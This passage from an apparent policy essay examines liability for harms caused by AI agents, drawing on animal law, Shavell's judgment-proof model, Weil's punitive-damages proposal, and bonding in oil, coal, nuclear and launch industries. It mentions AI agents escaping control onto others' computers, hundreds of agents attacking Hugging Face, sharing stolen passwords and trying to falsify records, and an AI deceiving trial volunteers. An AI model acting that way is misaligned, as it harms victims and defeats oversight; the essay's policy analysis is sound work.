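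The wild-animal rule avoids most of this problem. If a developer has to pay whether or not it knew of the danger, ignorance no longer protects it, and testing helps it avoid accidents. This seems the best argument for putting the most capable models in that category. For less dangerous systems, legislators could require certain tests, so that no developer could gain by skipping them.

Publishing an evaluation might even protect a developer against some claims. If a business reads that an agent tends to exceed its instructions and then gives it access to the company bank account, the business has arguably accepted the risk voluntarily. Hugging Face had not accepted any such risk.

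### After an escape

Under section 6 of the Animals Act, anyone who owns or possesses an animal is its keeper. A person who stops owning or possessing it remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one. Someone who takes in a stray to return it or to stop it doing damage does not become its keeper just by doing so. If these rules applied to an escaped AI agent, the developer would remain liable while the agent ran on computers whose owners did not know it was there, because those owners would hardly have taken possession of it. A security company that captured a copy to contain it would not become liable as its keeper.

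The rules are harder to apply when somebody does take possession. A thief who steals a tiger becomes its keeper, but the zoo still owns it and remains a keeper too, so a victim could claim against either. A thief who steals an AI model usually takes a copy, and the developer still has the original. If the developer counted as the owner of the stolen copy, it would be strictly liable alongside the thief. But it could argue that it owned only the original, and if a court agreed, the victims might have a strict claim only against the thief, whom they may never find. Open-weight models make this problem worse, because everyone who downloads one would become the keeper of a new copy, and the developer could more plausibly say that it had given that copy away. An AI version of the Act would therefore need to keep the original developer liable alongside later keepers, at least for dangers already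 present when the model left its control.

Roman law was much more lenient toward the owner. According to Justinian's *Institutes*, a textbook of 533, a wild animal belonged to its captor only until it escaped and was either out of his sight or difficult to pursue. If an escaped bear then hurt someone, the victim could not sue the former owner under the ordinary action for damage by animals, because the bear was no longer his. But a separate edict penalised people who kept bears or lions near a public road.

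Applied to AI, the Roman rule would end a developer's liability just when the agent became most dangerous. It would also give the developer a reason not to search hard, because it would still own, and be liable for, an agent it could catch. The rule made some sense for bears, which could live in a forest without help and which another hunter might catch. An escaped agent would need someone else's computers and electricity, and there is no obvious reason why its developer should be the first to stop being liable for it.

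If a man's ox gored somebody, Roman law let him either pay for the damage or hand over the ox. This choice, known as noxal surrender, applied to domestic animals and meant that an owner never had to lose more than the animal was worth. Delaware's proposed AI companies would limit liability in a similar way, since their victims could usually claim only against the company's capital.

Handing over an ox gave the victim something useful and took a dangerous animal away from an owner who had failed to control it. Handing over a copy of an AI model would do neither, because the developer would keep the original and the victim would receive a hacking tool that it probably could not afford to run. Surrender would be a serious penalty only if the developer had to give up every copy, perhaps to a regulator that would delete them. That might be a useful way to stop an agent, but the victim would still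 need money.

### Scale, purpose and shared control

The harm a tiger can do is limited because it is a single animal and can attack only the people near it. Britain's Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976 requires keepers to have a licence and insurance, and an insurer can reasonably estimate the worst that might happen. By contrast, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The same fault could appear in every copy of a model at once, in many countries, before anyone had learned from the first accident.

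Animals also do not plan as these agents did. The elephant in *Behrens* was chasing a dog and did not intend to damage the booth, whereas OpenAI's agents shared stolen passwords and tried to falsify the record of what they had done. Horses do nothing comparable, so a farmer can learn from experience what sort of fence will hold them. A developer's past success in containing its models is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a farmer's record with his horses, and it becomes weaker as the models become more capable. This supports making the developer liable even when its precautions looked adequate.

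Animal law can deal with shared control up to a point. An owner and a rider may both be keepers of the same horse, and a victim can sue either. One keeper can also sue another. When a woman died riding a horse that was unusually afraid of farm machinery, her estate sued the horse's owner. The developer of an AI agent may know about its harmful tendencies, while the business that deploys it decides which accounts it can reach and a user gives it the instruction that leads to the harm. It is better to make them all liable to the victim, and let them argue afterwards about who should bear the cost, than to make the victim work out what went wrong inside the system.

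The victim must still find out whose agent caused the harm. After a hunt organised by a festival committee in Ireland, some beagles strayed and killed a farmer's sheep. He could not sue the dogs' owners because he could not tell which dogs had done it, and the committee was not liable because it no longer controlled them. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) points out that civil-law countries impose liability without fault on the keepers of motor vehicles as well as animals. Cars have number plates, which make their keepers much easier to trace. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it could not tell whose agent was responsible.

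## What happens when the harm exceeds the guarantor's assets?

Even if the victims find out whose agent harmed them and a court holds its developer strictly liable, they can collect only what the developer has and what its insurers pay. A defendant who cannot pay the full damages is called judgment-proof. The shortfall leaves victims partly uncompensated and also makes the harm more likely, because a company that cannot lose more than it owns has no financial reason to prevent damages above that amount.

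The standard analysis of this problem is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes him liable for $30,000, since either would take everything he has. He will take too little care, and may also do things he should not do at all.

### How much care a firm takes

The argument needs four quantities:

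- x is the amount spent on care.
- p(x) is the probability of a disaster, which falls as x rises.
- H is the harm that the disaster would cause.
- A is the most that the firm can lose.

Society does best when x + p(x)H, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. The firm instead minimises x + p(x)min(H, A), where min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm H and the firm's assets A.

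Suppose an AI model could cause $1 trillion of harm, so H is 1,000 in billions of dollars. Let the chance of disaster be p(x) = 0.01e^(-x/2), where x is the developer's spending on care in billions. The chance is 1% if the developer spends nothing, and every $1.4 billion it spends halves that chance. Spending is worthwhile until the last dollar reduces expected harm by exactly a dollar, which for society happens at x = 2 ln 5, or about $3.2 billion. A firm with only A at stake, where A is less than H, stops at x = 2 ln(A/200). If A is 200 or less, even the first dollar of care would reduce the firm's expected loss by no more than a dollar, so it spends nothing.

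| What the firm can lose ($bn) | Spending on care ($bn) | Chance of disaster | Expected harm ($bn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.2% | 2.0 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 0.4% | 4.0 |
| 300 | 0.8 | 0.67% | 6.7 |
| 200 or less | 0 | 1% | 10.0 |

The firm with $300 billion also has an incentive to build a model that should not be built. If it expects to earn $5 billion, it will go ahead, because its own expected costs are only $2.8 billion. But care and expected harm together come to $7.5 billion, and would come to $5.2 billion even with ideal precautions. If the disaster happens, the victims will get at most 30 cents for each dollar they lost.

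When the harm could exceed a firm's assets, strict liability can lead the firm to take less care than negligence would, because a firm can escape a negligence claim altogether by taking due care. If courts set due care at $3.2 billion in this example, any firm with more than about $368 billion at stake would spend the full amount, because that is cheaper than being careless and risking ruin. Under strict liability the same firm would spend only $1.2 billion. This counts against strict liability for the most dangerous models, but only if courts know what due care is, and Weil's case for strict liability starts from the fact that nobody does. Negligence also leaves the victims of a careful firm with nothing, and a firm with $300 billion would be careless under either rule.

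### What developers could pay

American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, a figure mentioned in AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). At that rate, a harm of $1 trillion is equivalent to 100,000 deaths. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, so an engineered pandemic that killed as many would cause over $10 trillion in harm, counting only the deaths. Courts tend to award somewhat less per death, but not enough to change the scale of these totals.

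Much smaller claims have ruined large companies. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) mentions three firms from which the US Environmental Protection Agency sought cleanup costs for toxic sites: Lyondell ($4.8 billion), Asarco ($3.6 billion) and Chemtura ($2.1 billion). All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered a fraction of its claims.

AI developers differ widely in how much they could pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, asked which of them could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. He thought most start-ups would probably go bankrupt, though Anthropic might be able to raise more money. He was unsure about OpenAI, which investors had valued at $300 billion in March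 2025 although its revenue the year before was only $3.7 billion. OpenAI's revenue has since grown to about $10 billion a quarter, but it made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

A valuation of $300 billion would put OpenAI in the third row of the table if we count what its owners could lose, which is what matters for prevention. The victims could collect far less. Much of such a company's value lies in its software, reputation and staff, and the staff could leave for a competitor the next day because California does not enforce non-compete clauses. Investors might not want to put in more money after a disaster caused by the company's own model.

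Insurance adds little to what a guarantor can pay. Trout says developers will probably rely on three kinds of policy, covering professional errors, injury and property damage, and cyber incidents. Hardly any of these policies mention AI, and they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that insurers have since been increasingly adding AI exclusions to the first two kinds. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in the filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities in the filing. Its insurance had not fully paid for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

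The amount of insurance anyone can buy is also limited. Weil told AXRP that policies top out at around $10 billion, and Trout puts the limit for a company that combines several policies at $20 billion. The surplus of all American property and casualty insurers, roughly what they would have left after meeting their obligations, is about $1.1 trillion, so a single $1 trillion claim would nearly wipe out the industry.

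Trout himself concludes that the race for market share distorts developers' decisions more than being judgment-proof does. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. He may be right about the race, but his thought experiment fits Shavell's model quite well. In the example, raising what a firm can lose from $300 billion to $320 billion increases its spending on care only from $0.81 billion to $0.94 billion. The $20 billion figure is what insurers can pay, and it is a poor measure of how much harm a model could do.

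### Putting the risk in a smaller company

A developer can reduce A, the assets it could lose, by putting the model in a subsidiary. Limited liability means that shareholders can normally lose only what they have put into a company. A parent company is a shareholder too, so if its subsidiary causes more harm than the subsidiary can pay for, the parent usually doesn't have to pay the rest. In the example, a developer with $1 trillion to lose would spend $3.2 billion on care. If it moved the model into a subsidiary with $5 billion, and a court respected the separation, spending nothing on care would make the most financial sense.

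Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs that companies do this. They studied dangers such as workplace exposures that cause disease many years later, which give a company time to hand the hazardous task to a separate firm before anyone falls ill. They linked a change in American liability rules in the early 1970s to a shift in how fast small corporations entered risky industries between 1967 and 1980. This suggests that companies were spinning off dangerous work, though small firms enter an industry for many other reasons.

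Akey and Appel had a cleaner test in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), where the U.S. Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up after insolvent subsidiaries. Some lower courts had been strict with parents before the decision and others had not, so Akey and Appel could compare plants in the two groups of regions. Over the next five years, the plants whose parents had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic pollution into the ground and cut back by 15–17% on changes to their production processes that would have reduced pollution. Output and employment hardly moved, so the extra pollution came from taking less care rather than producing more. The effect was concentrated in the subsidiaries closest to insolvency, as Shavell's model predicts. It was also much smaller than the model would predict if money were all that mattered, presumably because managers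 still had to think about regulators and their own reputations.

Moving risk into a financially weak company does not always save money. *Liability and organizational choice* points out that a nearly insolvent contractor will be careless, and that the extra accidents may create more liability than the arrangement avoids. An AI developer would face another difficulty because its most valuable asset is the model, and a subsidiary that owned the model would be worth suing. The obvious solution is for the parent to keep the model and license it to the subsidiary that runs the agents. Delaware's proposed AI companies would work well as such subsidiaries, so it would matter a great deal how much capital the state required their owners to put in.

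### Three remedies and how each can backfire

The simplest remedy is to allow only firms with enough assets to carry out the dangerous activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that such a rule keeps out the firms with the fewest assets but does not make the others more careful. The rule also excludes some firms whose work is worth the risk. For example, a chemical plant could cause millions of dollars of damage but be so unlikely to do so that the expected loss is only $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude an owner who had less than that but would willingly have paid $100,000 for the right to operate. The best requirement is therefore always lower than the possible harm. Requiring AI developers to have net assets of $1 trillion would have excluded every company that Trout examined, which amounts to a ban.

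Compulsory insurance is more selective, because a firm only has to afford the premium. The law has to require it because firms like these won't buy much insurance voluntarily. If the man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on his victims.

How well compulsory insurance works depends on whether the insurer can observe the firm's precautions and price them. Suppose the firm with $300 billion had to insure the remaining $700 billion. If the insurer could observe and price its precautions, the policy would cost about $1.4 billion and the firm would spend the full $3.2 billion on care. If the insurer could not observe them, the firm would spend slightly less than the $0.8 billion it spent without insurance, because the premium would leave it with less to lose. The policy would still do some good, because the insurer would have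 to charge nearly $5 billion, which would deter the firm from building a model that was not worth the risk. If such an insurer covered the whole trillion from the first dollar, the firm would have nothing at stake and would spend nothing on care.

No insurer sells $700 billion of cover, though, and it is unclear whether one could judge a developer's precautions when OpenAI's own leaders misjudged the warnings before the Hugging Face attack. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a limit on the largest possible loss among the conditions a risk must normally meet before insurers will take it on. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build a stronger market, but mainly so that more businesses will use AI rather than to cover a catastrophe.

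The third remedy is to make richer parties, such as the developer's parent company or lenders, liable for the harm. This works if they have assets at stake and can see and influence what the developer does. According to Shavell, a lender that cannot observe a firm's precautions will charge more interest to cover its exposure. The firm then has less to lose and takes less care, so it is usually better to make the lender liable for only part of the harm. Parent companies and lenders may also run down their capital to limit what a court could take from them.

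For AI, the natural candidates are the large technology companies that have financed the start-ups. Microsoft has a major stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet have invested heavily in Anthropic. They have hundreds of billions of dollars and supply computing power, which they could in principle cut off. Making them liable would help with paying for harm, preventing it and stopping it. But they might respond by selling their shares and continuing as ordinary suppliers. A rule like the one in *Bestfoods* would help even less, because a parent liable only when it runs a facility itself has good reason to stay out of its subsidiary's safety decisions.

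Even with these remedies, the money available for compensation is limited. Shavell also mentions criminal penalties, because an executive can fear prison even when the company has no assets left, and direct safety regulation, which is useful only if the regulator knows what to require.

### Charging for disasters that did not happen

Weil makes the more radical proposal that courts use punitive damages to make a developer pay in advance for disasters that it could never pay for afterwards. Courts award these damages on top of compensation, usually to punish malicious or reckless behaviour. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some become seriously ill and sue. They are owed compensation, but their case also shows that somebody released a system that deceives people to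 achieve its goals, and a cleverer system might have behaved well until it could do far more damage.

Suppose that releasing a system creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 million harm and a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of a $1 trillion harm. The larger harm has an expected cost of $1 million, which the developer will never bear if it can go bankrupt. Weil would collect that $1 million through punitive damages in the smaller cases. Since only one release in a thousand leads to such a case, the punitive damages in each would have to be a thousand times as large, or $1 billion, on top of the $10 million in compensation.

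Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for a plaintiff's award, S:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm that is too large to compensate, here $1 million. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, $10 million, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected, a thousandth of $10 million, or $10,000. EP measures how far precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of that figure over all compensable injuries. If EP and EA are equal, S is $1 billion. This result depends heavily on how CT is defined. At one point Weil describes estimating CT as working out how much harm the system has actually done. CT would then be $10 million, and the award would shrink to $1 million, far too little for his purpose.

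Victims might also decide to sue if they could win $1 billion. Hugging Face preferred to negotiate with OpenAI, but it might have sued if the break-in had counted as a near miss for something much worse. It would first have needed a valid claim for its ordinary losses.

The probability of a catastrophe would be hard to prove. A jury would have to decide from competing expert testimony whether it had been one in a million or one in a hundred thousand, and the award would be $1 billion in the first case and $10 billion in the second. Weil suggests that researchers could test whether a model is able to cause particular disasters and how likely it would be to try. He told AXRP that juries need not be accurate as long as they are not systematically biased. That is true in theory, but nobody could tell whether they were biased, because the disasters that would reveal the true odds have not happened.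 In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) adds that the signal to developers would be so noisy that they might consider it safer to invest in good lawyers than in preventing harm.

The constitutional objection may be harder to overcome. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the due process clause will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. Weil's award in the example is a hundred times the compensation. Ten years earlier, in *TXO v. Alliance*, the court had upheld an award more than 500 times the actual damages, partly because of the harm the defendant's scheme could have done if it had succeeded. But the defendant, TXO, had acted in bad faith, whereas Weil wants punitive damages even where a developer was merely negligent or not at fault. He concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that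 no precedent bases such damages on risks that never materialised. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. Although a statute could remove the need to prove malice, it would still have to satisfy the due process clause.

The scheme also needs small harms to occur as warnings before a catastrophe. In the example, there are a thousand small harms for every catastrophe, so the damages for each are $1 billion, which a large developer could pay. If there were only ten, the damages for each would have to be $100 billion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. Weil accepts this limit. He also accepts that a developer might learn to prevent the small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely, which is why his formula gives so much weight to EP. In the worst case, a system capable of planning would avoid giving any warning.

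For cases like that, Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more capable, so that a developer would have to convince a cautious insurer before training one. He was due to present the same combination of strict liability, insurance and punitive damages in a talk advertised by Harvard College (2026). Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, among others, think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disputes this in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. If warnings turn out to be rare, their argument is stronger than Weil's, because a regulator can act before anyone has been hurt.

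### When nobody is left to sue

Some harms could prevent even a solvent developer from being held liable. If an AI system caused human extinction, there would be no claimants or judges, and even a lesser catastrophe might leave no functioning courts to hear the survivors' claims. The developer's owners would suffer too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but as Weil told AXRP, losing your own life is not the same as bearing the full harm of eight billion deaths.

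A developer can only be made to pay for the risk of human extinction in advance, because afterwards there would be no court to order the payment and nobody to receive it. Punitive damages can in principle cover this risk, since a court collects them before the catastrophe, but the sums are discouragingly large. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone now alive has an expected cost of $80 billion, without counting future generations. If only one in ten releases with that risk produced a warning first, the developer would owe $800 billion in each warning case. A state could not take over the debt either, since, as Trout notes, governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks.

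## Have bonds worked in other dangerous industries?

No bond could cover a harm of $1 trillion, let alone human extinction. But legislators have often demanded guarantees from companies that may do more damage than they can pay for. Oil wells, coal mines, nuclear reactors and rocket launches provide decades of evidence on whether these guarantees help.

### Oil and gas wells

When an oil or gas well stops producing, somebody has to plug it with cement, or it may leak into groundwater. Plugging earns the owner nothing, so an owner close to bankruptcy is tempted to walk away. A well is called an orphan when no solvent person or company is responsible for it, and the state usually ends up plugging it.

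Before 2002, Texas required very little financial security from its oil and gas producers. Under a 1991 law, a producer with a clean record could pay $100 a year instead of posting a bond. Others could pay a fee of 3% of the bond or give the state a claim on their equipment, according to the House Research Organization, which analyses bills for the Texas House. In 2001 the legislature voted to require bonds from all producers. A producer could post $2 for each foot of well depth, or a blanket bond of $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more.

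In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used this change to test whether firms behave differently when bankruptcy protects them less. Each producer needed a bond from its next annual licence renewal, and the renewal date depended on the month it had first registered. The timing was therefore close to random, so Boomhower could compare producers that already had bonds with similar ones that did not need them yet.

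*Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015), an earlier version of the study, reports that about 97% of bonded producers bought a guarantee instead of depositing their own money. The premium was typically 1–2.5% of the bond each year but could exceed 10–15% for a firm with weak finances or a poor safety record. A safe firm with five average wells might pay $330 a year, while a risky one might pay $2,475 and possibly have to post collateral too.

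Many small producers left. In the year the rule took effect, 28% of the smallest fifth of firms gave up their licences, up from 16.5% the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. Small producers that remained cut their output by about 5%. Boomhower's online appendix also reports large environmental improvements:

- Departing firms left 65% fewer orphan wells for each lease they had operated.
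- Violations of the rules on water protection and plugging fell by about 25%.
- Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69%.

The blowout figure is the least certain. Boomhower could count blowouts only for the whole state, and he measured the change from June 2001, when the law passed, months before anybody needed a bond. The fall was 51% when he used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. The result for violations is more convincing because, as the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) points out, violations fell among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones. Stricter enforcement or a change in the oil price would probably have affected both groups.

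These effects are surprisingly large for such small bonds. An average well was 3,300 feet deep, so at $2 a foot its bond was only $6,600. The most likely explanation is that sureties caused much of the effect by charging risky firms more or refusing to deal with them. A firm that had been paying the state $100 a year now had to persuade a surety to back it, and the surety would lose money if it misjudged the firm.

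The bonds have been much less successful at paying to plug the wells that producers still abandon. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas, still lists blanket bonds of $25,000, $50,000 and $250,000, although consumer prices have risen by more than three-quarters since 2002. The state spent $95.1 million on plugging 1,690 wells in the first 11 months of the 2026 fiscal year (Lindley, 2026, *Monthly Report of State Managed Well Plugging Activities*). That is about $56,000 a well, twice the average of two years earlier. A producer that abandoned 99 such wells could leave the state with a $5.6 million bill and only a $50,000 bond to cover it.

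Texas had 5,728 orphan wells in September 2011 and 10,029 in August 2025, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *2025 Oilfield Cleanup Program Annual Report* (2025). By July 2026 the state had 12,185. The increase shows how little a fixed sum is worth after 20 years, but it does not contradict Boomhower, since there might have been even more orphan wells without the bonds. Fees on the industry pay for most of the plugging, so careful producers cover the costs of careless ones. Taxpayers now contribute too, and Inside Climate News' *Texas Legislature Increases Well Plugging Budget as Backlog Grows* reports a one-off appropriation of $100 million.

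Producers can also sell a well before it becomes a burden. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. About 8% of wells change operator in a typical year, and the less valuable ones tend to go to smaller firms. Five years after a sale, a well that no longer produces is 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than an unsold one. Some of these sales make economic sense, because small firms have lower costs and can keep an old well going for longer. But a large company can also use a sale to get rid of a cleanup bill that the buyer will never pay. Texas approves a transfer only if the buyer has a sufficient bond, but a buyer with 20 wells can add 50 more without raising its blanket bond.

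The federal government made the same mistake for longer, setting minimum bonds for drilling on public land in 1951 and 1960 and not raising them until 2024. By 2023 the average bond was $3,873 per well, while cleanup cost an average of $71,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026). The 2024 rule raised the minimum from $10,000 to $150,000 for a single lease and from $25,000 to $500,000 for all of a producer's leases in a state.

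In June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management (2026), which manages most of this land, proposed returning to the old amounts. It argues that high bonds tie up capital and discourage drilling, and that it can still demand more from risky companies when it reviews their bonds. It had that power before, but Taxpayers for Common Sense, a campaign group, cites a finding that 82% of bonds were at the minimum. New Mexico and Utah are moving toward higher bonds. *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026), by the Environmental Defense Fund, another campaign group, reports that New Mexico will require $150,000 for each well at the highest risk of abandonment.

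### Coal mines

American coal companies have to restore the land they have mined and guarantee the cost in advance. Regulators base the amount on what it would cost them to finish the work, so in principle these guarantees match the cost much better than the bonds on oil wells do. But many states let large companies use a self-bond, which the Western Organization of Resource Councils, a network of campaign groups, defines as a promise to pay without any collateral. The company is then both principal and guarantor, so the guarantee adds nothing to what it already owes. *Financial Assurances for Reclamation* (2017), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, compared the guarantees in several mining and energy industries and found that self-bonds were allowed only in surface coal mining.

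Self-bonds rested on the idea that the biggest coal companies were too financially strong to fail. Between August 2015 and April 2016, the three largest, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy. The Western Organization of Resource Councils puts their self-bonds at $2.3 billion, while Insurance Journal (2016) reported roughly $3.6 billion, citing the companies' securities filings.

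The financial test meant to give warning did not work. Audubon's *Here's the Ugly Mess Coal's Decline Could Leave Behind* reports that Arch had not met the test since 2012, but a loophole let parent companies submit a subsidiary's accounts instead of their own. A presentation from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy quotes a February 2015 federal fact sheet that defended this practice as fully legal. Arch and the subsidiary filed for bankruptcy less than a year later.

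Regulators could have demanded proper bonds as the companies weakened. Mining Technology, drawing on a GAO report, says they were reluctant to do so because the cost might have made the companies' finances worse. That was a reasonable fear, but it means that a guarantee which the regulator can tighten later may never be tightened when it matters. Once the companies were in bankruptcy, Wyoming settled for promises of a small part of what it was owed:

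| Company | Cleanup liability in Wyoming | Amount promised | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha | $411 million | $67 million | 16% |
| Arch | $486 million | $75 million | 15% |
| Peabody | $790 million | $127 million | 16% |

The public avoided most of the cost. The companies kept mining while they reorganised, and Arch and Peabody replaced their self-bonds with third-party guarantees as they left bankruptcy. They could do so because their best mines were still worth running. If creditors had closed the mines instead, the states would have had little more than the promises in the table.

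In 2018, GAO recommended ending self-bonds, when regulators held about $10.2 billion in coal guarantees of all kinds (Environmental Protection, *GAO Recommends Eliminating Coal Mine Operators' Self-Bonding*, 2018). But as GAO noted, only Congress can end the practice nationwide, because the federal mining statute lets each state decide whether to accept self-bonds. Congress has not done so. Wyoming tightened its rules in 2019 to give more weight to credit ratings.

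A frontier developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars might well offer something like a self-bond, and it would look at least as safe as Peabody once did. But its self-bond would have the same weakness. Falling demand for coal bankrupted the mining companies and made them more likely to abandon their mines. Similarly, a disaster caused by a developer's model would create claims against the developer and destroy much of the wealth meant to pay them.

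### Nuclear power

Wells and mines eventually need cleaning up, but a nuclear accident may never happen. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, insurers had almost no experience to base premiums on. Private insurers offered $60 million of cover for each plant, and the government promised another $500 million. The $560 million total reflected what insurers would sell and Congress would promise, rather than the harm a reactor could do. A study by Brookhaven National Laboratory that year put property damage from the worst accident it considered at up to $7 billion, about 12 times the total cover.

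Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with one from the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Congressional Research Service (2025) describe the current layers:

- Private insurance pays the first $500 million.
- The operators of all 95 reactors in the pool then pay up to $158 million for each reactor, about $15 billion altogether. They pay these "retrospective premiums" only after an accident.
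- If that is not enough, each operator may have to pay a surcharge of up to 5%, or $7.9 million a reactor.
- Beyond that, Congress decides whether to provide more.

The first three layers add up to about $16.3 billion, which is also the cap on the industry's liability. Collecting the full $158 million for each reactor would take more than six years, because an operator need not pay more than about $25 million of it a year. The amounts rise with inflation, unlike the bonds on Texas wells, and Congress has made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report on whether the scheme still suits the industry. The commission's 2021 report had to consider what was known about nuclear safety and how much private insurance was available. In 2024 Congress extended the act to the end of 2065.

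The main American test was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers quickly opened a local office and gave money to families who had left their homes. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the private cover then available, and no other operator had to contribute. The scheme handled payment well, but the accident had released little radiation and caused little harm outside the plant.

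The 2011 Fukushima disaster was far worse. In late 2023 the Japanese government estimated its total cost at 23.4 trillion yen, or about $160 billion. Much of that is for dismantling the reactors and cleaning up the land, but compensation alone accounts for 9.2 trillion yen (more than $60 billion), nearly four times the entire American pool.

Japanese law had made the plant's owner, TEPCO, liable without limit but had required only 120 billion yen of cover, just over 1% of the compensation. TEPCO could not pay the rest, so victims depended more on the state's willingness to pay than on the company's unlimited liability. The government advanced the money through a new public body, took control of TEPCO in 2012, and is recovering its outlay from TEPCO and other nuclear operators over decades.

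It is hard to say how much the American scheme has done to prevent accidents, because an operator also risks losing its plant, which probably concerns it more than a retrospective premium does. The accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months. An AI developer would not automatically suffer a comparable loss, because its model works as well after a break-in as before. OpenAI did shut down most of the models related to its prototype, but by choice.

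### Rocket launches

The rules for commercial space launches come closest to basing the amount of cover on the possible harm. Under the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, a company must insure against the "maximum probable loss" from a launch or show that it can pay for it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates this loss from factors such as the rocket's fuel, its route and the number of people underneath. For claims by the public, it ignores any loss with less than a one-in-ten-million chance of happening. Congress has capped the required cover for these claims at $500 million.

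PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements* explains that the government may pay claims above the required insurance, up to $1.5 billion plus inflation since 1989 (roughly $4 billion today), but only if Congress provides the money. Whoever is legally liable is responsible for anything above that limit. Congress has repeatedly renewed this temporary arrangement, and SpaceNews reported in December 2024 that a defence bill would extend it to September 2028. An industry representative quoted in Satellite News' *Launch Indemnification Extended Another Five Years* (2004) called the arrangement "actually a business proposition" and thought American launch companies would probably wither without it.

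Nobody knows how well these layers would work, because no launch has tested the upper one. The same representative said in 2004 that American commercial launches had never had a catastrophic failure. Dramatic failures since then have done little harm to the public. When a SpaceX Starship rocket broke up over the Turks and Caicos Islands in January 2025, the FAA received only one report of damage there, to a car.

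If the FAA underestimates the probable loss, the launch company saves on insurance and the public takes on more of the risk. Congress ordered the FAA to check that its method was fair to both sides, but GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) found that the FAA's evaluation did not fully address what Congress asked for.

### What made the difference

| | Who sets the amount | Is a third party's money at risk? | Does the guarantor check on the operator? | Who pays above the limit |
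| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas wells | The state, by a fixed schedule | Yes, the surety's | Yes, mainly before it sells the bond | Other producers through fees, and taxpayers |
| Coal self-bonds | Regulators, from the cost of cleanup | No | There is no separate guarantor | Taxpayers, if the company closes |
| Nuclear power | Congress, with inflation adjustments | Yes, insurers' and other operators' | Yes, insurers inspect plants | Congress decides |
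| Rocket launches | The FAA, from the risk of the launch | Yes, the insurer's | Mostly leaves this to the FAA | The government up to a limit, if Congress agrees, then whoever is liable |

Texas required bonds that were far too small, yet they still changed how producers behaved. The coal states required roughly the right amount but accepted promises that were nearly worthless when the states needed them. The obvious difference is that in Texas a surety stood to lose its own money. For prevention, who provides a bond seems to matter more than how large it is. But for compensating victims, only the size matters, and most of these schemes set it too low.

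Legislators could quite easily avoid some of the sizing mistakes by raising the bond automatically with prices, as they do for reactors, and by charging for each well instead of each company. An AI bond that covered any number of agents for one flat sum would repeat the fault of the blanket bond. Legislators could also write increases into the rule, so that they did not depend on a regulator standing up to a company in trouble. Protecting a bond from politics is harder. The federal government took more than 60 years to raise its well bonds and proposed reversing the increase two years later, even though the cost of plugging a well is easy to look up.

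### What frontier AI lacks

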